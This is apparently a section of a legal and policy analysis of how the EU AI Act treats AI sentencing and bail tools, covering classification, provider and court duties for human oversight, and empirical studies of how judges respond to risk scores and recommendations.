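| Tool | Relevant provision | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score for reoffending | Point 6(d), arguably also 8(a) | Yes, unless banned | It profiles the person, so no exemption is available |
| Draft reasons for a sentence | Point 8(a) | Yes | It interprets facts and law and applies one to the other |
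| Precedent finder that reads the facts | Point 8(a) | Yes | It selects the law for this case and suggests how it applies |
| Keyword search | None | No | It retrieves material without interpreting it |
| Transcription of a hearing | None | No | It records what people said without analysing it |
| Check of a finished draft for omitted facts | Point 8(a), with an exemption under Article 6(3)(b) | No, but the provider must document and register it | It helps to improve work that the judge has already completed |

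Adding a function can change whether a tool is high-risk. A transcription system may become high-risk if it also selects the key arguments from the hearing. A tool that corrects the style of a judge's text is exempt, but one that generates the reasoning is not. The AI in the Rotterdam experiment was a borderline case because it helped to structure and phrase the explanation of a criminal sentence. Whether it is high-risk would depend on how much of the reasoning the judges had written beforehand and on what the provider intended the tool to do.

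The check for omitted facts is the most debatable entry. Suppose a judge has drafted a five-year sentence, the tool points out that the draft does not mention restitution, and the judge reduces the term to four years. According to the Commission's general explanation of this exemption, an improvement should not alter the legal position of the person affected, but here it has shortened the sentence by a year. The Commission would presumably answer that the tool only raised a question and the judge decided how much weight to give restitution. That distinction is reasonable provided the tool does not suggest an answer, but the check would be of little use if it could never affect the sentence.

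### General models and their marketing

A general-purpose system has no single purpose, so the Commission examines how the provider presents it. If the provider describes the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats the high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable, such as using a capable language model to draft reasons for a sentence.

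A clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses may not be enough to keep a tool out of the high-risk category. For example, the terms might forbid "judicial decision-making" while the provider's website shows a judge using the product to analyse a criminal file. The legal definition of intended purpose includes sales material, so the website is evidence that the product is intended for high-risk use. An exclusion works only if it is clear and concrete and the provider keeps to it in all its materials.

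The Commission's approach goes somewhat beyond the text of the Act, which distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose. If foreseeable uses count as intended whenever the provider fails to exclude them, the distinction becomes hard to maintain, and many ordinary chatbots could be high-risk because of uses their providers never had in mind. However, a provider who advertises a product for every kind of work can hardly complain when a court relies on the advertisement. The Commission's approach is convincing for a product marketed to lawyers or public bodies, but less so for one whose marketing never mentions law. The CJEU may eventually adopt a narrower test.

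### When a court becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a court takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Changing the purpose is especially easy with a general-purpose model. For example, a court might license an office assistant whose provider has clearly excluded judicial use, connect it to case files, write standing instructions for drafting reasons and tell judges to use it for sentencing. The court has then probably given the assistant a new, high-risk purpose and become its provider.

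The result could differ if the supplier had marketed the same assistant for every purpose. On the Commission's view, the assistant would already be high-risk, and the supplier would remain the provider unless the court rebranded or substantially modified it.

Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must normally help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing where this is relevant to compliance. But these duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The court in the example would then have a provider's duties but no right under this provision to the information it needs to fulfil them.

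Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies a model or component for it. It is unclear how much this would help the court when the original provider has excluded high-risk use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until this is settled, a court should get the necessary information by contract before it adapts a general model, or choose a supplier that accepts the role of provider.

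### A judge who consults a public chatbot

Coverage is harder to determine when the court has not adopted the tool. Suppose the judge in the street robbery case opens a public chatbot without anyone's request or permission, describes the facts without names and asks for an appropriate sentence. Point 8(a) describes this kind of help, but it is uncertain whether the high-risk rules apply.

If broad marketing has already made the chatbot high-risk, the company that supplies it is the provider. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. The judge's use is professional, but the court could argue that it is not the deployer because it never authorised the chatbot. That would leave an individual judge with duties designed mainly for organisations. A supervisory authority might reply that a judge who passes sentence acts as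 the court, whether or not the court's administration knows about the chatbot. The court's argument would be weaker still if the court knew its judges were using chatbots this way and did nothing.

If the provider has clearly excluded judicial use, the chatbot is not high-risk to begin with. If a judge then asks it about a sentence, it seems more natural to say that the judge has disregarded its intended purpose than that the judge has changed it under Article 25. The Commission's statement that the circumstances of use by a judicial authority do not decide classification supports this reading. The opposite reading would mean that a single question makes the judge the provider of a system someone else built, with a duty to produce its technical documentation, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted.

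On the more natural reading, a judge who privately consults a chatbot may fall outside the high-risk rules, even without training or supervision, while a court that openly introduces the same chatbot for sentencing, with safeguards, falls within them. Data protection law and the duty to examine the defendant's case properly still apply to the judge. A court can also partly address this problem with a written policy that forbids public chatbots in casework or specifies which tools judges may use. But permitting a chatbot for sentencing may itself amount to a change of purpose.

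### Tools already in use

If a tool intended for public authorities enters service before 2 December 2027, Article 111 gives it until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly before then. The Commission's draft still gives the old cut-off date for entering service, 2 August 2026, because it predates the amending law.

OxRec shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a significant change. If the Dutch probation organisations bring it back before the cut-off, they may have until 2030 to comply. If they made the corrections in 2028, it would be less clear whether they still had until 2030. Correcting errors so that the software works as its designers intended is arguably not a change of design, even though it would alter many of the risk categories. Replacing the formula with a new machine-learning model would much more clearly be a significant change.

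The rule could discourage improvements, because an organisation that redesigns an old tool may have to comply at once instead of later. Courts that use a general model over the internet have less control over such changes, because the supplier may replace the model. A court that relies on the extra time should therefore record which version it uses and when the supplier changes it. The ban in Article 5(1)(d) has no such transition period and already applies to both old and new tools.

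## What the supplier and the court must each do

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk sentencing tool must ensure that people can oversee it (Article 14), and the deployer, usually a court, must assign suitable people to do so (Article 26).

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires an AI system's design, including its screens and controls, to allow effective oversight while the system is in use. A judge must therefore be able to oversee a drafting tool while working on the judgment, and an audit after the sentence has become final is not enough.

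Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider may intend a risk score only for deciding whether to suspend a prison term, but it can foresee that some judges will impose a longer term because of a "high" rating. The provider could reduce this risk by withholding the score until the judge has set the length of the term.

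Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the tool, where technically feasible, or leave them to the court. A tool that proposes sentences could hide its proposal until the judge has entered a provisional sentence, and could link each stated fact to the relevant page of the file. But the provider cannot build in the time to read that page or a colleague with whom to discuss a doubtful case. It can only specify that the court should supply them.

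This arrangement gives the provider a reason to shift work to the court. An instruction that "the judge must check every output" takes almost no effort to write, whereas linking facts to their sources takes engineering. The wording of Article 14(3) seems to allow a provider to rely on instructions alone. However, Article 14(1) applies to the design, so a tool whose statements can't be traced to their sources would be hard to defend, regardless of the instructions supplied with it.

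The provider must also verify the oversight measures as part of its risk management and assess them in the technical documentation, according to *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from VDE, a German electrical engineering association. A court could ask for that assessment before it buys the tool. Under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, smaller companies may use a simplified form for this documentation, but their tools must meet the same requirements.

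### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five abilities for overseers but names hardly any specific features that would provide them, so a court has to judge whether a given feature does.

**Understanding the tool and spotting anomalies.** Overseers must be able to understand the tool's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions. The provider could supply reference cases with known correct results for the court to run after installation and every update. This check might have exposed the defects in OxRec, which a chart of changes over time would probably have missed because they were there from the start. A notice that "results may contain errors" does not meet the requirement, because it is true of every tool and does not help anyone recognise an error.

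**Staying aware of automation bias** matters particularly when a system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker, as sentencing tools do. A tool could show each judge a private record of their provisional sentences, its own suggestions and their final sentences. A judge who had moved towards the suggestion in 28 of 30 cases would have reason to ask why. Judges would probably soon learn to click away a warning about over-reliance shown at every login, even though it looks like compliance.

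To interpret a risk score, a judge needs to know what event it predicts and over what period. A suitable display might show that about 35 of 100 people with the same recorded facts were convicted again within two years, and that this includes minor offences. A red, amber or green label is easier to read, but it doesn't show where the cut-offs were set. A judge could also take red to mean "dangerous" when the score mainly reflects the chance of another theft.

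The judge must be free to **disregard or override the output** in any particular case, or not to use the tool at all. One simple way to protect that freedom is to leave the sentence field empty, so the judge has to enter a figure whether or not it matches the suggestion. If the tool instead fills in five years, the judge might be able to accept that with one click but have to justify any other figure in writing. The judge could still override it, but agreeing would be much easier. Reasons for overrides help a court find a tool's faults, so a better design would ask for a short reason whether the judge accepts or changes the figure.

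**Stopping the system.** Article 14(4)(e) requires a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. For a sentencing tool, a safe state presumably means that hearings can continue without it and that nobody relies on output that may be faulty. A tool would meet this requirement if an authorised official could suspend it for the whole court and see which pending cases already contained its output. A button that only stopped text from appearing on one judge's screen would not be enough, because the unfinished draft would stay in the document and other judges would go on using the tool.

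### The court's duties under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, which here is the court. The court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A judge may know sentencing law well and still need training to interpret a risk score. A judge also has authority over the sentence but perhaps not over the contract for the tool, and a clerk who checks drafts may have no authority to reject them. Support must surely include time, which a court fails to provide if its case targets assume that judges will accept the tool's drafts.

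The court must also take technical and organisational measures to ensure that people follow the provider's instructions. This gives a company's manual unusual influence over judicial work. Many instructions will be sensible, such as a ban on using the tool on juveniles if the provider tested it only on adults. But an instruction to depart from the tool's suggestion only in exceptional cases would conflict with the judge's ability to override it and with judicial independence. Article 26(3) preserves the court's other obligations under EU and national law, so the court could not use the manual to justify restricting its judges in this way.

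Article 26(4) requires the court to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose. If a clerk uploads the prosecution's papers to a tool that summarises case files, but not the defence's proof that the robber repaid the victim, the summary will leave out the repayment however well the tool works. The article does not mention accuracy, but data protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

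The court must monitor the tool as the instructions describe and, where relevant, pass information to the provider, which needs it for its own monitoring plan. The European Parliament and Council require the Commission to issue guidance on that plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk duties begin to apply.

If the court has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the tool's use. It must also, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The court must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to any importer or distributor and the authority. A serious incident includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, according to *Amendments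 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

A draft might qualify if it stated the wrong statutory range and so led to an unlawfully long prison term. A wrong risk category is harder to classify. Nobody could establish afterwards whether OxRec's errors had changed probation officers' advice, so it would also be hard to show that the errors had led to a breach. The duty to suspend does not depend on such proof, so it is the more useful safeguard for risk scores, although it still depends on somebody discovering the defect.

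As a public authority, the court may not use a high-risk system that is not registered in the EU database, and it must tell the provider or distributor that it is missing. It must also keep the tool's logs and inform defendants about its use, which matters mainly when they challenge a sentence.

### Staff literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council have since amended it, and providers and deployers must now take measures to help their staff develop that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures must take account of what the staff already know, the context of use and the people affected.

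*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, counts the literacy requirement among the safeguards that the amendment weakened or complicated. One of the legislature's reasons was the burden on smaller enterprises, which hardly applies to a court that can imprison people. The change also weakens one defence of human oversight. In 2025, Corrêa and colleagues treated the requirement as part of the Act's response to the objection, among others, that overseers know too little to challenge a recommendation.

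The amendment does not lower the standard for people who oversee high-risk tools, because Article 26 still requires them to have the necessary competence and training. A one-hour online course might satisfy Article 4, but if a judge still could not interpret the risk score afterwards, the court would not have met Article 26. The weaker Article 4 duty matters more for people who do not oversee high-risk tools, such as a clerk who selects documents for upload or a judge who uses a tool that is not high-risk.

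### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before a court deploys a high-risk sentencing tool, it must assess how using the tool may affect fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* sets out that this duty applies to bodies governed by public law. The assessment must describe the processes in which the court will use the tool, how long and how often it will do so, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, how the court will carry out human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise.

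An assessment that says only "a judge reviews all outputs" would describe the oversight but be of little use. A more useful one would state when the judge sees the tool's suggestion, how much time the judge has to review it, and who can suspend the tool. Writing this down before deployment may reveal that nobody has the power to suspend it.

The 2026 amendment lets the court refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where that document already meets an obligation under Article 27. EDRi welcomes that the fundamental rights assessment was kept but warns that cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows it to data protection. A data protection assessment may thoroughly cover who can read a probation report but not whether judges impose longer sentences after seeing the AI system's suggestion. The amendment permits references only for obligations the court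 has already met, so the court would still have to assess that effect.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard, so national authorities may require stricter scrutiny before a public body deploys a tool. It contrasts this with providers' duties, which the Act fully harmonises so that AI systems can circulate freely in the EU. On this view, a member state could require courts to show, before they use a tool, that judges catch its errors, which is close to what Green proposed. The state could not so easily impose extra design requirements on the company that sells the tool.

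The AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, must develop a questionnaire template to help with the assessment. The Commission has also said it is preparing guidelines on the assessment and on the duties of providers and deployers.

A court that wants to check a tool for bias may need data on characteristics such as ethnic origin, which data protection law restricts. The new Article 4a does not require this check, but it exceptionally allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect or correct serious bias. The court may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and it must not give anyone else access to the restricted data. It would therefore have to carry out the check itself, and many courts may lack the expertise.

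### What a provider needs from the maker of a general model

A company that builds a sentencing tool on another company's general model is responsible for the whole tool under Article 14, including the model. To explain the tool's limits to a judge, the company needs to know how often the model omits facts from long files, how well it handles the country's legal language, and whether the same question can produce different answers. The company also needs to know when the model's maker plans to replace it with a new version.

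*Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, requires the maker to give companies that intend to build the model into their systems documentation that enables them to understand its capabilities and limitations well and comply with their own duties. *Annex XII*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include a general description of the model, the maximum size of its inputs and information about its training data. A provider could use this information to check whether a 900-page file fits into the model, but not whether the model will detect proof of restitution on page 640.

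Article 53 expressly mentions evaluation results only in the documentation that the maker must give to the authorities on request. A provider could argue that it also needs those results to understand the model's limitations, but the maker may protect its trade secrets. In any case, the maker has probably never tested the model on robbery sentences in the country concerned, so the provider will have to do that itself.

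Training a general model further on past judgments does not usually transfer its maker's duties to the provider of the sentencing tool. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a general model becomes the model's provider only in exceptional cases. The original maker must still provide the documentation, but it describes the model before the extra training, so the tool's provider needs to test how the modified model behaves.

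The documentation duty does not apply to free and open-source models whose parameters are public, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A provider that uses an exempt model may receive little information from the maker. However, it can run the model on its own computers, test it as often as it likes and keep the same version for years, which may be more useful to a court than documentation.

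The written agreement between the provider and its model supplier can fill some of these gaps. Under the amended Article 25(4), the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Breaching this duty can now lead to fines. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general models, although the publisher of a free model seems unlikely to negotiate with everyone who downloads it. A small legal technology company may also struggle to get good terms from a large model maker. A court could ask to see the terms on error rates and version changes before it buys the tool.

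### Where the text falls short

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not set a numerical standard. Suppose judges are tested on draft judgments containing 20 material errors and find 12. Nothing in the Act determines whether that is enough. Since oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, a court should presumably expect a higher detection rate when a person may go to prison, but two courts could reasonably choose different thresholds.

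A single figure for every high-risk system would make little sense, because the Act covers uses as different as marking exams and assisting with sentencing. But while Article 15 requires the provider to declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions, no provision requires anyone to declare how many of the tool's errors people catch. A court that wants such a figure has to obtain it through its own testing.

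Article 14(4)(b) requires only awareness of automation bias, although VDE lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that human oversight must ensure. A provider could explain the bias clearly, find that judges follow wrong suggestions as often as before, and argue that it had complied. A defendant might reasonably answer that oversight by people who habitually defer to the tool is not effective under Article 14(1). The provider could reply that the legislature chose the word "aware" because no provider can control how a judge thinks.

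Article 14(5) requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification but not for sentencing. One reason may be that a face match is either right or wrong, while two judges can disagree about a sentence without either being mistaken. That reason does not apply to the facts in an AI-generated summary, which a court could voluntarily have a second person verify. A panel of three judges would not automatically provide this check, because all three could miss the same mitigating fact if they read the same summary before discussing the case.

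The planned European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, EN 18229-1, might settle some of the practical details. VDE reported in February 2026 that it was still under development, and it remained unfinished in October. It is due to cover measures built into the system, measures for deployers to take, and the competence that the instructions should require of overseers. But a standard written for all high-risk systems is unlikely to specify how many errors a sentencing judge should catch.

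### Supervision and judicial independence

According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, member states must assign enforcement of these duties, for AI used in law enforcement and the administration of justice, to data protection authorities or to other bodies designated under the same conditions. Under Article 74(8), their work must not affect the independence of judicial authorities or interfere with their activities "when acting in their judicial capacity".

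The authority can inspect the provider's documentation and the data used to develop and test the tool. It can also obtain the source code if this is necessary to assess the tool and other checks have proved insufficient. It can do all this without questioning a judge about a case. If it found that a tool regularly understated statutory maximums, it could act against the provider while judges continued sentencing without the tool.

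Supervising the court is more delicate. The authority could presumably check whether the court had trained its staff, completed its impact assessment and given someone the power to suspend the tool, because these are administrative matters. It could not order a judge to explain why a robber received five years when the tool had suggested four. An order that judges must record a provisional sentence before seeing the suggestion would be harder to classify, because it would regulate how a judge deliberates without dictating the outcome. Courts could avoid a dispute over such an order by adopting the rule themselves.

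The Act's wording suggests that the authority keeps some role in supervising national courts' use of sentencing tools, although a court might claim that every such use is judicial and therefore beyond the authority's reach. Article 74(9) excludes supervision of the CJEU entirely when it acts in its judicial capacity, whereas Article 74(8) forbids interference with national courts but does not exclude supervision. The extent of the authority's role remains uncertain, and an authority that wants to avoid conflict with judges may concentrate on the provider.

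When one company makes both a general-purpose AI model and a tool built on it that drafts sentencing reasons, the Commission supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. The AI Office normally has exclusive power over systems that a company builds on its own model, but the European Parliament and Council exempted systems for the administration of justice. An omission in a draft could originate in either the model or the tool, so the two supervisors may need to share what they find.

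## How judges respond to machine recommendations

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a judge be able to disregard a tool. The evidence on whether judges do so, and in the right cases, comes from psychology experiments and from courts that have already used such tools, mostly risk scores in the United States. Some of it concerns bail rather than sentencing. A bail decision determines whether, and on what conditions, an arrested person goes free before trial.

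### Automation bias and its two errors

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe automation bias as over-reliance on automated advice when the person should also consider other sources of information. Under this definition, a judge who follows wrong advice is not necessarily biased. Suppose a software defect gives a robber a "high" risk rating and nothing in the file contradicts it. A judge who accepts the rating makes a mistake that more care would not have prevented. The judge would show automation bias if the file contained a psychologist's report that undermined the rating, but the judge only skimmed it because the rating seemed to have settled the matter.

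The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, a drafting tool gives the maximum sentence as ten years when the statute sets it at eight, and the judge relies on the tool's figure without checking the statute. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a judge overlooks a robber's repayment of the victim because a summary left it out. Counting how often judges override the tool cannot reveal errors of omission, because the judge has neither accepted nor rejected anything.

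Workload is one cause of automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that people's responses to decision aids vary with workload and with individual styles of thinking. A judge who has to pass a dozen sentences in a day can't read everything, and is likely to skip the original papers when a summary is available. Courts that adopt AI because they have too few judges are therefore introducing it in conditions that make the bias more likely.

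Past accuracy also builds trust. If one draft in 50 contains a material error, a judge who checks every draft will usually find nothing and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers in psychology, law and AI, describes an imaginary medical system that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%. The doctors would have to recognise the system's mistakes although they make more themselves. According to the article, people already struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as AI systems become more advanced. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but the judge may be more likely to miss each one.

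The third cause is diffused responsibility. A clerk may assume that the judge will check the draft, the judge may assume that the provider has tested the tool, and the provider may instruct the court in its manual to verify every output. Each then has a reason to check less carefully than if they were solely responsible.

### Anchoring, selective adherence and distrust

Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen influences their later numerical judgement. Suppose a judge reads in a newspaper that a robber she is about to sentence "faces six years". She thinks little of the newspaper but still decides on five years instead of four. Because anchoring doesn't require trust in the source, a tool's suggested sentence could influence even a judge who considers the tool worthless. Warning judges that a tool is unreliable might therefore reduce automation bias without reducing anchoring.

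Selective adherence is the tendency to follow machine advice when it fits one's prior beliefs and disregard it when it does not. A judge who believes that robbers from a certain neighbourhood are dangerous might cite the tool's score when it is "high" but dismiss a "low" score on the grounds that statistics cannot capture an individual. The judge would override the tool often enough to look independent while using it only to support a prejudice.

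*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) studied American pretrial hearings. According to a news report on the research, techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), judges said in interviews that they neither adopt nor reject the algorithms' advice wholesale, but use it selectively, for "deeply human" reasons. Selective use is not always selective adherence, however, because a judge may have a good reason to ignore a score, such as its reliance on an outdated conviction.

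Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to discount advice because a machine produced it. For example, a tool might correctly warn a judge that a planned sentence exceeds the statutory maximum, but the judge might dismiss the warning because they believe computers should not be used in sentencing, and so pass an unlawful sentence.

Judges may also ignore a tool without distrusting it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study in Pennsylvania, found that judges largely ignored a new risk instrument for sentencing and attributed this mainly to how the courts and the sentencing commission had organised its use. The study also criticises other research for assuming, without evidence, that judges and other officials tend to rely uncritically on predictive tools.

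A single decision rarely shows which response occurred. If a judge had four years in mind, saw a suggestion of five and imposed five, the cause could be automation bias, anchoring or selective adherence. It could also be good reasoning, if the tool's output included an aggravating fact that the judge had overlooked. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Telling some judges that a figure came from a machine and others that the same figure came from a colleague would show whether the source matters. Comparing how judges whose leanings are already known respond to harsh and lenient suggestions would test for selective adherence.

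### Measuring how far a judge moves

Psychologists measure the influence of numerical advice by its weight. For a sentence, the formula is:

weight of advice = (final sentence − provisional sentence) ÷ (suggested sentence − provisional sentence)

The provisional sentence is the one the judge writes down before seeing the tool's output. If the judge writes 48 months, the tool suggests 60 and the judge imposes 54, the weight given to the advice is (54 − 48) ÷ (60 − 48) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the judge stays at 48 months, 1 if the judge adopts the suggestion, negative if the judge moves away from it, and greater than 1 if the judge overshoots it.

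The formula is undefined when the tool's suggestion equals the judge's provisional sentence, because the denominator is then zero. It is also unstable when the two are close. If the tool suggests 49 months and the judge moves from 48 to 50, the weight is 2, although the sentence has hardly changed. The weight also doesn't measure whether the judge had a good reason to move. A judge is right to adopt the suggestion in full (a weight of 1) when the tool has corrected a miscalculated range, and to ignore it (a weight of 0) when it rests on somebody else's criminal record.

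The formula does not apply directly to risk scores, because they don't include a recommended sentence length. A researcher could ask the judge to estimate the probability of reoffending before and after seeing the score, then use the two estimates to calculate the weight the judge gave it. But this would measure only the score's influence on the judge's prediction, which is one factor in the sentence.

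### Irrelevant numbers in sentencing experiments

The best-known experiments on anchoring in sentencing are by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, whose 2006 paper Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. In these experiments, German judges and other legal professionals read descriptions of criminal cases and chose a sentence.

In one experiment, participants considered a rape case and imagined a journalist phoning to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a particular figure, which was one year for some and three years for others. Those who heard "one year" then gave an average sentence of about 25 months, and those who heard "three years" gave about 33. The question contained no information about the case, yet the 24-month difference between the figures produced a difference of eight months, or a third as much, between the average sentences.

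In another experiment, on a shoplifting case, participants determined the prosecutor's demand by throwing a pair of dice. The researchers had loaded the dice to always total either three or nine. Participants who threw a three gave average sentences of about 5.3 months, compared with 7.8 months for those who threw a nine. The difference of 2.5 months is about 40% of the six-month gap between the two demands, even though the participants had thrown the dice themselves and knew the number was arbitrary.

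These fractions resemble a weight of advice, but each participant gave only one sentence, so the researchers compared group averages rather than how far individual judges moved. The cases were also hypothetical. Arbitrary numbers may influence sentences more under German law, which gives judges a statutory range but no starting figure, than under English law, where guidelines already provide a deliberately chosen anchor.

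Evidence from real courts provides some support for anchoring. A 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl used mistakes that people had made when calculating guideline sentences, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count its results as consistent with anchoring. They also describe research on bail from 1975, long before machines supplied recommendations to courts. Judges said that they considered many factors, such as the charges, the person's record and local ties, but they seemed to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation.

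### Bail decisions in Kentucky, Wisconsin and Utah

A 2011 Kentucky law, an early test of mandatory risk assessment, required judges to consider a risk score when deciding bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson studied the law's effects using data on more than one million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes in bail setting faded as judges returned to their previous habits. After accounting for different regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

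The fading is evidence against the idea that judges grow steadily more dependent on a tool, but it does not show that they had good reasons for abandoning the tool's advice. They could have returned to old habits because the scores were uninformative, or because nobody reminded them to use the scores.

Other changes in the same period can distort a study that compares decisions before and after a reform. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from a trial that ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula converts the scores into a recommendation.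 Court staff calculated the PSA in every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even.

The first analysis covered 1,891 cases. The judge released people without requiring money in about three-quarters of cases, both without the PSA (705 of 943) and with it (705 of 948). Showing the judge the PSA also had no clear overall effect on missed court dates or new crimes. There were tentative signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

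In a later paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the recommendations did not significantly improve how well the judge distinguished people who would miss court or reoffend from those who would not. The PSA on its own tended to do worse than the judge, in particular by recommending cash bail for people who would have attended court and not reoffended if released without it.

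Their data also show why agreement with a tool is a poor measure of reliance on it. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the PSA was available and in 69.9% when it was not, because the judge's decisions and the tool's recommendations were often based on the same facts. Only the difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) reflects the tool's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the trial followed the PSA 70% of the time, but that figure includes the many cases in which they would have made the same decision without it.

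Ben-Michael and colleagues' case counts show how agreement with the tool could increase while the overall rate of cash bail stayed unchanged. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. Where the tool recommended release without payment, cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. The second group of cases was larger, so the two shifts almost cancelled out. Neither estimate is precise, since the first shift is a little over twice its standard error and the second a little under twice.

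In a newer trial, judges were more lenient on average when they saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyse 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. Judges there were much harsher than the PSA recommended. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the PSA and in 46.1% when they did. Among only the cases in which the PSA recommended release, the share with cash bail fell from about 80% to 72%. Judges' decisions barely changed in the other cases, so the overall share of people released without payment rose from about 18% to 24%.

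The evidence that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed includes only the Wisconsin trial because the Utah result came too late. The Utah result weakens the impression that judges hardly respond to risk scores, but it does not show over-reliance, since judges still rejected more than seven in ten of the recommendations for release. The comparison of decisions cannot by itself show whether the extra releases were wise.

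The difference between Utah and Wisconsin may come from the paper files, the judges' initial severity or both. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Wisconsin data to examine how the estimated average effect changes when the real judge is replaced with simulated judges who respond to the score in different ways. A trial therefore measures a tool's effect on particular judges in particular conditions, and a court elsewhere cannot assume that its own judges would respond the same way.

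### Sentencing in Virginia

The most detailed evidence on sentencing itself comes from Virginia. In 1994 its legislature decided to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and from July 2002 courts across the state used a risk score to select them. The score added up points for factors such as age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. It applied to people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended custody. If the score fell below a cut-off, the judge received a cover sheet with the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked.

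*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied a system that recommends an alternative to jail or prison for offenders whose risk scores fall below a cut-off. It compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably an effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations evidently influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

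The study then compared sentences before and after the reform, using offenders whom the score did not cover as a control group. On average, the reform changed neither the rate of incarceration nor the length of sentences for nonviolent offenders, but judges gave less custody to people with low scores and more to people with high ones. The study found no robust evidence that this shift reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), likewise found no detectable gains in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

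Age explains much of the disagreement between the judges and the tool. The tool rated young defendants as higher risk because young people reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency because young offenders seem less culpable. Compared with older defendants, young defendants' risk of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences lengthened by 12%. According to Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, the increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had fully complied with the recommendations. It is hard to call these overrides algorithm aversion, because the tool estimated risk and the judges also had to consider blame. Discouraging them from departing from the score would have made their sentences less faithful to the purposes of sentencing.

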